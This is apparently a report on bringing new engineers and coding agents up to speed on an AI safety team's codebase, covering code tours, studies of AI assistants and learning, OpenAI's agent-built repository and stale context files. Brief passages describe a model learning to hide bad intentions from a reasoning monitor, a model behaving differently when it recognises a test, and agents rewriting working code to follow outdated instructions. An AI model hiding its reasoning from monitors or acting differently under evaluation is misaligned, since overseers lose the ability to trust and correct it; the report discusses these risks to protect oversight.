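| Expert time for one topic | One newcomer | Six, arriving separately | Six, arriving together |
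|---|---|---|---|
| Live walkthrough | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| Code tour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

If the team's code has twelve such topics, tours save 18 expert hours when the engineers arrive separately and take two extra hours when they arrive together. In the second case the tours may still be worth making, because the expert can spend those six hours in a quiet month. Walkthroughs would take four hours of the expert's time in the first week of a crunch, when everybody else needs the expert too.

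Kara and colleagues did not measure how much of the 10–40 hours the tours saved. Those hours cover questions, check-ins and reviews of the newcomer's work as well as walkthroughs. All five learners said they would ask fewer questions after a tour, but nobody counted the questions they asked afterwards. One expert said onboarding had shrunk to a few minutes of set-up and guidance plus his prepared tours, but he had made tours of only two features, so this is more a hope than a finding.

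### What carries over to a research codebase

The team of twelve in the earlier example shares a problem with Bankhet's maintainers. Only two of its members knew the evaluation code well enough to explain it, and in a crunch both would be as hard to reach as Beko's two managers. Its documentation is probably thin too, and new colleagues will be just as reluctant to interrupt. A senior developer at Beko suggested using tours in a crisis, when somebody has to act quickly on unfamiliar code and can't wait for the expert.

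But Bankhet is nearly twenty years old and changes little, so a tour of it should stay accurate for a long time. Kara and colleagues acknowledge that tours go out of date when the code changes, but say they are quick to remake. At 30 minutes each, a few tours are quick to remake, but a team that rewrites its evaluations every month won't keep redoing twelve. It should make tours of the parts that change least, such as how a run starts, where the sandbox comes from and where the logs go. It could record explanations of newer code when somebody happens to be giving one.

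Failures in research code can also be easier to miss. If Bankhet goes wrong, payments stop, whereas a misleading evaluation score can easily go unnoticed. A tour of the code alone would teach a newcomer how the score is calculated but very little about when to distrust it. The expert would also have to show some old logs and point to the line where the team first realised that a result was wrong.

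Some code may also be too sensitive for an outside AI service, especially if it contains test questions about dangerous subjects or details of an unreleased model. Lacy can instead use a model that runs on the company's own computers, though Kara and colleagues tested Lacy only with Gemini.

Microsoft's idea needs less adapting. A pull request that corrects a typo shows whether a newcomer can change the code, but an AI safety engineer also needs access to the models, the computing cluster, the sandbox and the team's stored logs. A better first task would be to run ten questions from an old evaluation on a model the team has already tested, compare the new score with the old one, and submit a one-line change that records the result. This should take less than a day, and if the engineer can't finish it, the team will know which permission is missing with eleven weeks left to fix it.

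## AI assistants that answer questions about code

Once the six engineers can run the team's code, they will have questions about it, and the two experts who could answer are busy. Many programmers now ask an AI assistant first. For *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 developers and managers at the bank BNY Mellon about the assistant GitHub Copilot. One said getting help used to mean "poking people individually". Others compared the assistant to a co-worker or a friend. An assistant should suit newcomers like Beko's, who didn't like to interrupt senior colleagues, if its answers are right and people learn enough from them.

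### How an assistant finds an answer

Suppose a safety team is training a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks. In the training conversations, a user makes a request, and the model reasons about it in writing before replying. A newcomer sees that the training code masks part of this text and asks an AI assistant why.

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes. During training, the model predicts each token in turn, and the loss measures how badly it did. The training program then adjusts the model to reduce the average loss:

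average loss = (m₁ℓ₁ + m₂ℓ₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Here ℓ is the loss on one token, and m is 1 if the token counts toward the training loss and 0 if the team has masked it. The model learns nothing directly from predicting masked tokens.

The assistant starts by searching the repository for words like "mask", which might turn up 40 lines in 12 files. It opens the most likely files and finds the function that sets m to 0. Then it checks the settings for this run, because the function may have several options. If it can run code, it runs one conversation through the function and counts the tokens. It might find 300 tokens of request, 400 of reasoning and 200 of reply, with only the reply unmasked. The assistant can then answer that the run masks the request and the reasoning, so the model learns only from its replies.

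AI assistants often fail to find the files they need. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents find the right files, such as the code behind an error message or the tests for a particular function. In the logs of 287 samples, the agents opened none of the right files in 27–35% of cases. An assistant that misses a run's settings file can still write a fluent answer about the default settings, which the run may not use.

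Running code also depends on a working software environment. In *RepoEviAgent*, Hu and Xing (2026) built a benchmark for assistants and sorted the environments into those that could run a project's own tests, those that could only build or load the program, and those that didn't work at all. A newcomer whose environment doesn't work at all also gets worse answers, because the assistant can only read the code.

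### Reasons that nobody wrote down

The newcomer now knows what the run masks but still doesn't know why. Masking the request is common practice because the team wants a model that writes replies, and an assistant can explain this from general knowledge. Masking the reasoning is a less obvious choice. In this example, the team monitors the model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and it feared that training on the reasoning would teach the model to hide them. But a team might also write identical code because the reasoning came from an older model that made a lot of mistakes.

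If the assistant gives the second reason, the newcomer might remove the mask as soon as the team has better data. Reasoning would then make up 400 of the 600 tokens that count, and the team's monitor could become useless without anyone noticing.

| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Which tokens does the run mask? | In the code and settings. Running one conversation confirms it. |
| What happens if we remove the mask? | In an experiment, which the assistant may be able to run. |
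| When did the team add the mask? | In the version history. |
| Why did the team add it? | In a comment or an old review discussion, if anyone wrote it down. |
| Does that reason still hold? | With the people who run the project now. |

Better search helps with some "why" questions. *RepoNav* (2026) describes a tool that helps agents move around a repository file by file. In a standard test, the tool improved agents' answers to every type of question, especially "why" questions that need evidence from several files. So assistants probably miss some reasons that a team wrote down. Search cannot find a reason that exists only in an expert's memory, and in that case the assistant should report that it found none. *Agent Retrieval Bench* tests separately whether agents can do this, with 50 cases in which the repository contains no relevant file and 32 in which the agent has the wrong repository.

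### Testing the answers

To find realistic questions for *RepoProbe*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,233 answered discussions from software projects on GitHub, kept the 2,613 that were clearly about understanding the code, and refined that set further. They turned each answer that developers had accepted into a ten-point checklist of technical facts and used it to grade the models' answers. They found a persistent gap between how clear the models' answers were and how correct they were.

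A substantial share of the failures came from "edit bias", where a model proposes changing the code before understanding it. In one case the user only needed to change a setting, but the model suggested rewriting core parts of the program. A newcomer who asks why the mask exists could similarly get a neat proposal to delete it.

Hu and Xing's benchmark, from November 2026, has 334 questions in five programming languages. Agents may run the programs to check their reasoning, and an answer passes only if it meets every essential criterion. If a correct answer needs four facts and a model gets each one right 90% of the time independently, it passes only 66% of the time. This strictness is reasonable because a newcomer who acts on an answer with one wrong fact may break something. Hu and Xing found that the performance of five leading coding models varied substantially with the programming language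 and the type of question, so a good result on Python code doesn't guarantee one on C++.

A safety team should expect worse results on its own code than on famous public projects, which a model may have seen in training. Researchers have tried several ways to limit this advantage. Yang and colleagues used only projects created since January 2024, although newer models may have seen those too. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) uses less popular projects and leaves out questions that a simple search could answer. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) separates 528 questions about code from 100 that depend on documentation, to distinguish reasoning about a program from recalling its documentation. The team could also run its own test, in which an expert asks the assistant 20 questions from past newcomers and marks the answers in an hour or two.

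### Anthropic's trial of learning with AI

Newcomers may get correct answers and still know very little. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. After a warm-up without AI, the engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. The engineers knew about the quiz but had been told to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

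The engineers with AI took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and funded Shen's fellowship, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. It was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

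The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the engineers with AI by how they had used it.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
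| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69% in about 23 minutes, while the 12 in the first three averaged 33% in about 24 minutes. Relying heavily on the assistant didn't save time overall, although the four people who handed everything over to it did finish first.

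These groups are very small, and the engineers chose their own way of working, so someone who asks good questions may learn quickly with any tool. Sorting the groups by their quiz scores also makes the difference between them look larger than it would in a new trial.

An earlier pilot with 20 people helps explain why AI saved little time in the main study. In the pilot, the AI group was clearly faster, and 90% of them finished, compared with 60% of those without AI. But the people without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. The main study gave participants syntax hints, and the difference in speed mostly disappeared. Engineers transferred to a safety team will often get stuck on such trivial problems, which they can safely hand to an assistant.

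### Asking for explanations

Trials in other subjects also suggest that it is better to ask an assistant for explanations or hints than for solutions, though their overall results differ. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. That would move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain lasted a week. The people who gained had asked the assistant to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm fell mainly on those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

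All of these people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison between explanation-seekers and solution-seekers has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's table. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial that avoids this problem by randomly assigning 95 undergraduates to study construction engineering with lecture slides, an AI assistant, or the assistant plus guidance on a structured way of questioning it. On a test without AI, students who had the assistant alone did about as well as those with slides, while students with the guidance scored 0.86 standard deviations higher. This is a single small trial, and construction engineering isn't software. But guidance takes little effort to provide, and a team could fit it on one page that tells newcomers to predict what a piece of code does before asking, request an explanation with any code, and fix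 at least some errors themselves.

People also tend to misjudge how much they have learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without any. They did better with AI than they did alone. Without AI, those who had earlier asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. A manager who watches an engineer close tasks quickly with an assistant will probably overestimate how well that engineer could check someone else's work.

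### METR's trials of experienced developers

In a 2025 METR study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

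This result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It was also never a good way to predict how AI would affect newcomers. The developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and they reported that the AI didn't use important tacit knowledge about their projects. Becker and colleagues noted that their results were consistent with large time savings in unfamiliar code.

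A follow-up by METR (2026), which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the original study, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably underestimates of the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers admitted holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so METR couldn't measure exactly how long each task took.

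METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, and median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its staff saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with a coding agent, which it considered a soft upper bound on the real benefit.

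Newer tools therefore almost certainly help experienced developers, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. People can also like a tool that saves them little time. At BNY Mellon, 86% of developers who answered a survey were satisfied with Copilot, while about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week.

### Finishing a task and judging other people's work

METR measured how quickly people finished a task, while Shen and Tamkin's quiz measured whether people understood the code well enough to find faults in it afterwards. A safety team needs both speed and understanding, but it doesn't need the same balance of the two from every member.

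In a twelve-week surge, finishing a task matters more than understanding it for most of the newcomers' work. An engineer who labels failed test runs doesn't need to understand the whole evaluation, because comparing the labels with an expert's will show whether the result is poor. The team also has only a few weeks to benefit from what the engineer learns. Understanding matters more for people who review code or check results that have no objective test, since their mistakes could change the release decision.

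In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked for explanations took 13% to 23% longer than those who handed the whole task to the AI. If the same proportion applied to a three-week ramp-up, which is a large extrapolation from a 20-minute task, it would add two to three and a half working days. Three days from someone half as productive as an expert are worth 0.3 expert-weeks, so the extra learning would be justified if its benefit to reviewing were worth roughly that much.

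Suppose the engineer then takes over four hours of expert review a week for eight weeks, and works as fast as the expert would. That frees 0.8 expert-weeks and takes 0.4 expert-weeks from the engineer's other work, a net gain of 0.4. So four hours a week is roughly enough to make up for the time spent learning, before counting any serious mistake that the engineer catches. The team of twelve could ask two of its six engineers to learn the evaluation code properly, and let the other four rely on the assistant for tasks with a clear test of completion.

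Even those four shouldn't talk only to the assistant. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they program with AI, they talk to peers less often and feel less in control of the code. Fewer interruptions save experts time, but newcomers also learn through conversation that the team's priorities have changed.

### What researchers need to measure again

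Shen and Tamkin's assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with the GPT-5 series and later models. Programmers used it through a chat window, whereas many now use coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning even more, because people would no longer have to think about wording their questions, but they didn't test this. Anthropic has also replaced the Claude models in METR's first trial several times, and the Claude Opus 4.8 agents described earlier could run experiments for two days.

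A useful new trial would give engineers a current agent and a private codebase they have never seen. Researchers would record the time until an expert accepts each engineer's first result. A week later, the engineers would look for planted mistakes in somebody else's work without using AI. All the engineers should do the same tasks, so that nobody could hold back the ones that suit AI. METR has suggested this as one possible redesign.

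A control group without AI may no longer be practical. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 25–35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. It would be easier, and more useful to a safety team, to compare engineers who use the agent however they like with engineers who follow a page of guidance.

### Practical limits for a safety team

Like Lacy, an assistant may send sensitive code to an outside company, but the assistant picks the files itself, and the newcomer may not notice which ones it opened. Unpublished test questions could then end up in a later model's training data. A team inside an AI company can use its employer's internal model. A team outside one may have to run an openly available model on its own machines, and should test the model's answers before relying on it.

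The team should also restrict what an assistant can open and run. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 860 Microsoft developers for *To Copilot and Beyond*, and one condition the developers set for new AI tools was that a tool should have only the access it needs. A safety team has an extra reason to restrict access if it suspects that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In that case, it shouldn't let the model read the tests to explain them.

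Newcomers also have more trouble spotting wrong answers. The experienced developers in METR's first trial had five years' knowledge of the code to judge by, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A new engineer with the same assistant might have accepted most of them. Current models make fewer errors, but this also gives people less practice at looking for them.

The best protection is to ask the assistant for evidence that a newcomer can check. The developers studied by Choudhuri and colleagues wanted to know where an AI tool's information came from and how certain it was. For the training run, the assistant should name the file and line that set the mask and supply a command that prints the masked tokens. It should also mark which parts of its answer it found in the repository and which it inferred. The newcomer could then confirm within minutes that the run masks the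 reasoning, and would see that the assistant had only inferred why.

An assistant can also mislead by accurately quoting an outdated document. Suppose a design note from January explains that the team masked the reasoning because an older model had written it badly. The team replaced the data in March and kept the mask to protect its monitor, but nobody updated the note. Choudhuri and colleagues observe that documentation falls further behind as AI speeds up changes to code. Deleting an outdated note takes a minute. A team can also use an instruction file to tell the assistant to check each document's date against recent code changes.

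Newcomers can keep a shared list of "why" questions that the assistant couldn't answer from evidence because nobody wrote down the reasons. If the six engineers each add ten questions in their first week and half are duplicates, an expert has 30 to answer, which takes an hour and a half at three minutes each. The expert should put each answer in a comment beside the code, where the assistant will find it when the next person asks.

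## OpenAI's repository written for AI agents

Many of a team's extra workers in a crunch may be AI agents, and the team has to teach them too. A coding agent normally starts each session with no memory of the project. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes an agent as a newcomer every time. If an agent misunderstands the sandbox, it will repeat the mistake in later sessions unless somebody writes the correction where it will read it, whereas an engineer needs to be corrected only once. Suppose the team of twelve starts 20 agent sessions each working day, and a quarter of them need the same three-minute explanation from an expert. Those explanations would take 15 hours over twelve weeks, while writing the explanation down might take ten minutes.

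Agents therefore depend heavily on legible infrastructure, meaning code, tools and records arranged so that a stranger or an AI agent can learn how they work without asking anyone. OpenAI has described what happened when one of its teams built a whole product this way.

### The experiment

In late August 2025, a few OpenAI engineers started a software product in an empty repository, with the rule that no person would write any of its code. They described tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to carry out. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months the repository held about a million lines, including tests and documentation. Three engineers had directed roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

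The team later grew from three engineers to seven, and pull requests per engineer increased. Brooks would have predicted the opposite, because the number of pairs who might need to coordinate rose from 3 to 21. Perhaps the engineers rarely needed to ask each other questions because the answers were in the repository. But OpenAI also released newer models during those months, and the team kept improving its tools, so the increase may have little to do with how easily the new engineers fitted in. Lopopolo doesn't say how long they took to become useful.

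OpenAI reported these figures itself and had no control group, such as a second team building the same product by hand. It also sells Codex, and Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes in the commentary *Harness Engineering* that the company has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

The number of pull requests is also weak evidence of useful work, as Microsoft's researchers acknowledged about their own figures. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. To review every line, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day. The team made human review optional, and agents did almost all of the reviewing.

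### From one big file to a map

Early progress was slower than the team expected. Lopopolo thinks Codex was capable enough but lacked the tools and structure it needed. Whenever an agent failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it to the repository.

They began by giving the agents knowledge of the project. Codex starts each session by reading AGENTS.md, a context file, which is a file in a repository that gives coding agents standing instructions. The engineers first tried putting everything into one large AGENTS.md, which caused several problems. A model can only consider a limited amount of text at once, and the file left less room for the task and the code. When the engineers labelled everything important, the agents couldn't tell which instructions mattered most. Rules went out of date and people stopped maintaining them. It was also hard to write a program to check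 such a long, unstructured document.

The engineers then cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines and used it as a map to a folder of documents. An index of the design documents records whether someone has verified each one. Another document lists a grade and the gaps for every part of the product. Large pieces of work have written plans with logs of progress and decisions, and finished plans stay in the repository. An agent starts from the map and opens only the documents it needs.

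In a safety team's repository, an agent assigned to change the cyberattack evaluation would follow the map to that evaluation's page. From there it could reach the plan in which the team decided to drop the 15 leaked questions. It would not have to load anything about the team's other projects.

The engineers put all this in the repository because the agents couldn't see chat messages, Google Docs or anything that existed only in people's heads. Lopopolo compares an agent to someone who joins the company three months after a chat discussion settled a design question and has no way of knowing about the discussion.

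The engineers also gave the agents access to the running product. An agent could start its own copy, open it in a browser, and search its logs and performance data. This let it reproduce a bug and check a fix without a person copying error messages to it. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, and many ran overnight.

### Rules that software enforces

Written rules weren't enough to keep the code consistent. The engineers divided each area of the product into six layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and allowed code in one layer to depend on others in only one direction. A linter, a program that looks for faults in code without running it, enforces this rule. The team wrote the linter's error messages as repair instructions, so an agent learns how to fix a mistake just after making it.

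A safety team could do the same with mistakes that newcomers often make. For example, a linter could block any Inspect evaluation that would have a model grade its own answers, and explain why in the error message. An expert would then not have to catch the problem in review.

OpenAI's engineers similarly use automatic checks to confirm that documents are current, link to one another and have the expected structure. An agent also searches regularly for documents that no longer match how the code behaves, and opens pull requests to correct them. Lopopolo doesn't report how often the agent's corrections are right.

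The code needed similar upkeep, because agents copy the patterns they find, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, but they couldn't keep up. They then wrote down their standards as rules and had agents check regularly for violations. A person can review most of the resulting fixes in under a minute. If all twelve members of the safety team spent every Friday cleaning up code, they would use 28.8 expert-weeks over the crunch, more than the 25.5 that six well-prepared engineers would add.

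A safety team shouldn't copy every part of this approach. OpenAI's engineers let changes through with few checks because agents can easily fix mistakes later, while waiting for a person holds up the work. Lopopolo admits that this would be irresponsible in a project where changes arrive more slowly. It would be especially risky in a safety evaluation, where people may not notice a mistake before the release decision.

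Böckeler wrote that OpenAI's measures keep the code tidy and maintainable, but objected that the account leaves out how the team verified that the product did what it should. This is a little harsh, since agents did test their fixes in the running product. But Lopopolo gives no defect figures, so it is hard to tell how well that testing worked.

### Controlled tests of context files

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested context files on their own in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They gave four combinations of coding agent and model real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Of these tasks, 300 came from popular projects that had no context file, and 138 came from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written one. The agents worked without a context file, with one written by an AI system, or, in the less-known projects, with the developers' own. A solution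 counted as a success if it passed a set of tests.

| Context file | Projects | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | Popular | −0.5% | +20% |
| AI-written | Less-known | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written | Less-known | +2.4% | up to +19% |

Chance could easily explain all three changes in the success rate. However, the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones, so having an agent write the file and leaving it unedited seems a poor approach.

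The agents followed their instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise almost never. They also ran more tests and searched more files, which helps explain the extra cost. Most of the instruction files contained an overview of the project, but they didn't help the agents find the relevant code any sooner.

A developer's file adds little to the cost of a task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the less-known projects, it raised the average from $1.15 to $1.30. Over a thousand tasks, that is an extra $150, the price of one hour of a researcher's time in Anthropic's trial of automated researchers. For a safety team, the main expense is the expert time needed to write the file and keep it accurate.

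Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models on 17 tasks from three Python projects, though one of the two agents attempted only 15. The agents got no context file, the full AGENTS.md, or a set of topic pages to open when needed, which is the closest of the three to OpenAI's map. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each condition. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of attempts with no file and 56% with either the full file or the topic pages. Codex succeeded in 59% with no file, 57% with the full file and 53% with the topic pages.

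Khatri found that agents whose attempts nearly succeeded had usually lacked skill, not information. In one task, the agent needed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. A general guide to the project would not have prevented this.

The files sometimes changed how an agent worked. One project's AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the full file, and 1.7 times with the topic pages. It finished about a quarter sooner with either the full file or the topic pages. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, in five tasks, and Codex saved no time.

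The trial was also too small to rule out a useful improvement. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point rise in the success rate, and that reliably detecting a 10-point rise would take 120 to 200 tasks.

### Why the two kinds of evidence can both be right

OpenAI's engineers changed their documents, tools, tests and code structure together, while the trials changed only the context file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, found that many failures that look like the model's fault begin in the system around it. Improving one part of that system often doesn't improve the final result. For example, even an excellent context file is of little use to an agent that can't run the program.

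The trials also measured whether an agent could make a single change to an established project that passed the tests, whereas OpenAI's engineers needed 1,500 changes to fit together. A function in the wrong layer may pass every test and still make later changes harder, but neither trial would have counted it as a failure.

Many of the tested files also repeated information an agent could find in the code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the README, a project's introductory page for people, doesn't cover. Khatri leaves open whether a file would help if it contained facts the agent couldn't work out. In the masked training run described earlier, one line saying that the mask protects the team's monitor would probably help more than a description of every folder.

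OpenAI's engineers may still be wrong about which of their measures helped. Someone could test this by removing the documents from one copy of the finished repository, the linters from another and the regular clean-up from a third, then giving agents the same long series of tasks in each. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### How quickly documents go out of date

Software documentation was unreliable long before AI agents. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) covers more than 3,000 GitHub projects. In most of them, the documentation had at some point referred to code that no longer existed.

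Developers know about the problem. In the Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 157 people gave substantive answers about documentation, onboarding and similar work. Of these, 46% wanted an AI tool to keep documentation up to date with the code, and 31% wanted one to help newcomers get started. One respondent called missing, incomplete or outdated documentation "arguably the biggest pitfall of development". Another complained that AI was making the problem worse by producing text that nobody would read or maintain.

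Ghimire and Damian studied how context files go out of date in 3,346 open-source projects. They estimated that 2.2% of the references to files and folders were wrong, which is similar to the rate in READMEs. Of the references that were correct when written, about 1% went out of date each month. At that rate, a context file with 30 references would have its first error after about three and a half months.

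Half of the references that went out of date did so within 20 days, perhaps because developers were still reorganising the code. The developers corrected 61% of them, mostly on the day they moved the code. The rest had typically been wrong for about two months when the study ended. So if the person who moves a folder doesn't correct the document straight away, the error may well last for a whole crunch.

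Rules about the structure of the code were much less reliable. Of 184 rules on which parts of a program could use which others, at least 33 (18%) were already broken on the day someone wrote them. In the examples that Ghimire and Damian inspected, the developers seemed to be describing the design they wanted, not the one they had. One project's developers prohibited a library that their code already imported in 107 places. A human newcomer would ask somebody about the conflict, but an agent may just follow either the rule or the existing code.

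In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested whether agents follow the code or a context file when the two conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and an outdated context file required another. For example, the code might report messages through a logging system while the file required print statements. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

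The agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu think this happens because agents receive the context file as an instruction and see the code only as information, and developers train models to rank instructions higher.

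Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own settings telling the agents to follow the existing code in any conflict and to report the conflict. After that, 91% of the choices followed the code, and Codex stopped rewriting it.

The sentence takes a minute to add, but it works only when the document is out of date rather than the code, as was the case in all 40 projects. In the project that prohibited a library, it could lead an agent to add a 108th import of that library. If an engineer on the safety team removed the mask from the training code by mistake, an agent would treat the mistake as the team's convention. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating, for each rule, whether it describes the current code or a goal, and which old code is exempt. A safety team could also mark a few rules, such as the one about the mask, as ones that agents must follow even if the code differs.

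### What automatic checks can catch

A program can compare the names in a document with the names in the code. Even OpenAI's Codex repository needed such a check in 2026. Xu and Wu report that, for 24 days, its AGENTS.md contained an instruction to update a deleted document.

These checks produce false alarms and miss some errors. Ghimire and Damian's program looked for the paths named in context files. They reviewed a sample of the paths it couldn't find, and only 42% were real mistakes. Many of the others were examples or were not paths in the repository. They also reviewed 40 structural rules that the program had passed and found that the code broke five of them.

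Checking whether a sentence is still accurate is harder. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, its instructions for agents still listed version 18 for another 13 days. A check on file names would not find this error, but an agent that reads both the instructions and the code might.

The reason for a piece of code can change while the code stays the same, as happened with the mask, so comparing the documentation with the code won't reveal the change. One developer in the Microsoft survey was happy to let AI document what code does, but thought it couldn't yet fully explain why. A safety team can therefore use a program to check file names and have its experts check the reasons. If the team has 30 reasons to check and an expert spends two minutes on each, a monthly check takes an hour.

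The best time to correct a document is when someone changes the code it describes. An automatic check can block any pull request that moves a folder while a document still lists the old location. The Microsoft developers wanted AI tools to propose small edits for a person to approve. Approving a corrected file name takes seconds, but an expert should read any change to the reasons a document gives.

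### What would help human newcomers too

Most of what OpenAI's engineers built would be just as useful to the six transferred engineers. Starting a working copy of the program with one command would remove some of the set-up delays that Microsoft's new hires complained about. In decision logs, the engineers could find many of the reasons for past choices that they couldn't find in the code. Error messages with repair instructions would help someone who doesn't like to interrupt an expert.

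Newcomers should also read the files meant for agents. Ghimire and Damian counted 41,090 references to files and folders in these context files, and only 1,857 in the same projects' READMEs. An overview of the folders didn't help agents find code faster, but it may help people, who can't search thousands of files in seconds.

Other choices suit agents better than people. An agent rereads AGENTS.md in every session, so each unnecessary line takes up context each time. A person reads a guide only once or twice, so it can be longer. OpenAI's engineers accepted code that people might find unattractive, as long as it was correct and later agents could work with it. They also sometimes had Codex write its own version of part of a public library. A human newcomer who knew the public library would then have to learn the private version, losing the advantage of a shared tool like Inspect.

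OpenAI's engineers started with an empty repository and still took five months, so a team with years of old code would find this harder. Böckeler compares adding such checks to an old codebase with running a code analyser on it for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts. A safety team can avoid most of the alerts by applying new checks only to the files it changes, and by writing documents first for the evaluations it expects to use in the next release.

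## ISARIC and RECOVERY: prepared research protocols in the Covid-19 pandemic

There seems to be no public record of an AI safety team that prepared for a crisis and then went through one, but medical research has such a record from the Covid-19 pandemic. In spring 2020, British hospitals were filling with patients whom nobody knew how to treat, and the people best placed to test treatments were busy caring for them. Two large studies still recruited thousands of patients. Researchers had written the plan for ISARIC's study years earlier, while they wrote the plan for RECOVERY in a few days. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much it helps to write a plan in advance.

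### A protocol for an unknown disease

A study's protocol sets out which patients researchers will include, what they will measure and how. The International Severe Acute Respiratory and emerging Infections Consortium (ISARIC), a research network, worked with the World Health Organization (WHO) to write a protocol for describing patients in any outbreak of a new infection. *Long Covid in adults discharged from UK hospitals after Covid-19* traces this protocol to an international consensus in 2012.

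ISARIC wrote its protocol without knowing which disease would come. *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19* (Docherty, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) explains that the protocol let hospitals enrol people with a "high likelihood of infection", because a new disease may have no diagnostic test. An overwhelmed hospital could still take part at the lowest tier, where staff only copied information from routine medical records, which needed no consent in England and Wales. The higher tiers added blood and other samples, with consent.

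Much of the approval was in place too. The approval numbers in *Outcome of COVID-19 in hospitalised immunocompromised patients* suggest that an English ethics committee cleared the study in 2013 and a Scottish one in 2020. The WHO's committee approved the international protocol, but according to *Immune dysregulation through longitudinal lymphocyte trajectories and their clinical determinants*, each country and hospital still had to meet local requirements.

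The British researchers activated the study on 17 January 2020, two weeks before the UK reported its first confirmed case. Between 6 February and 19 April, 2,468 research nurses, administrators and medical students enrolled 20,133 patients in 208 hospitals, an average of about eight patients each. These patients made up 34% of all Covid-19 admissions in England, Scotland and Wales. The researchers identified obesity as a major risk factor, which the data from China had not highlighted, and sent regular reports to the government's scientific advisers.

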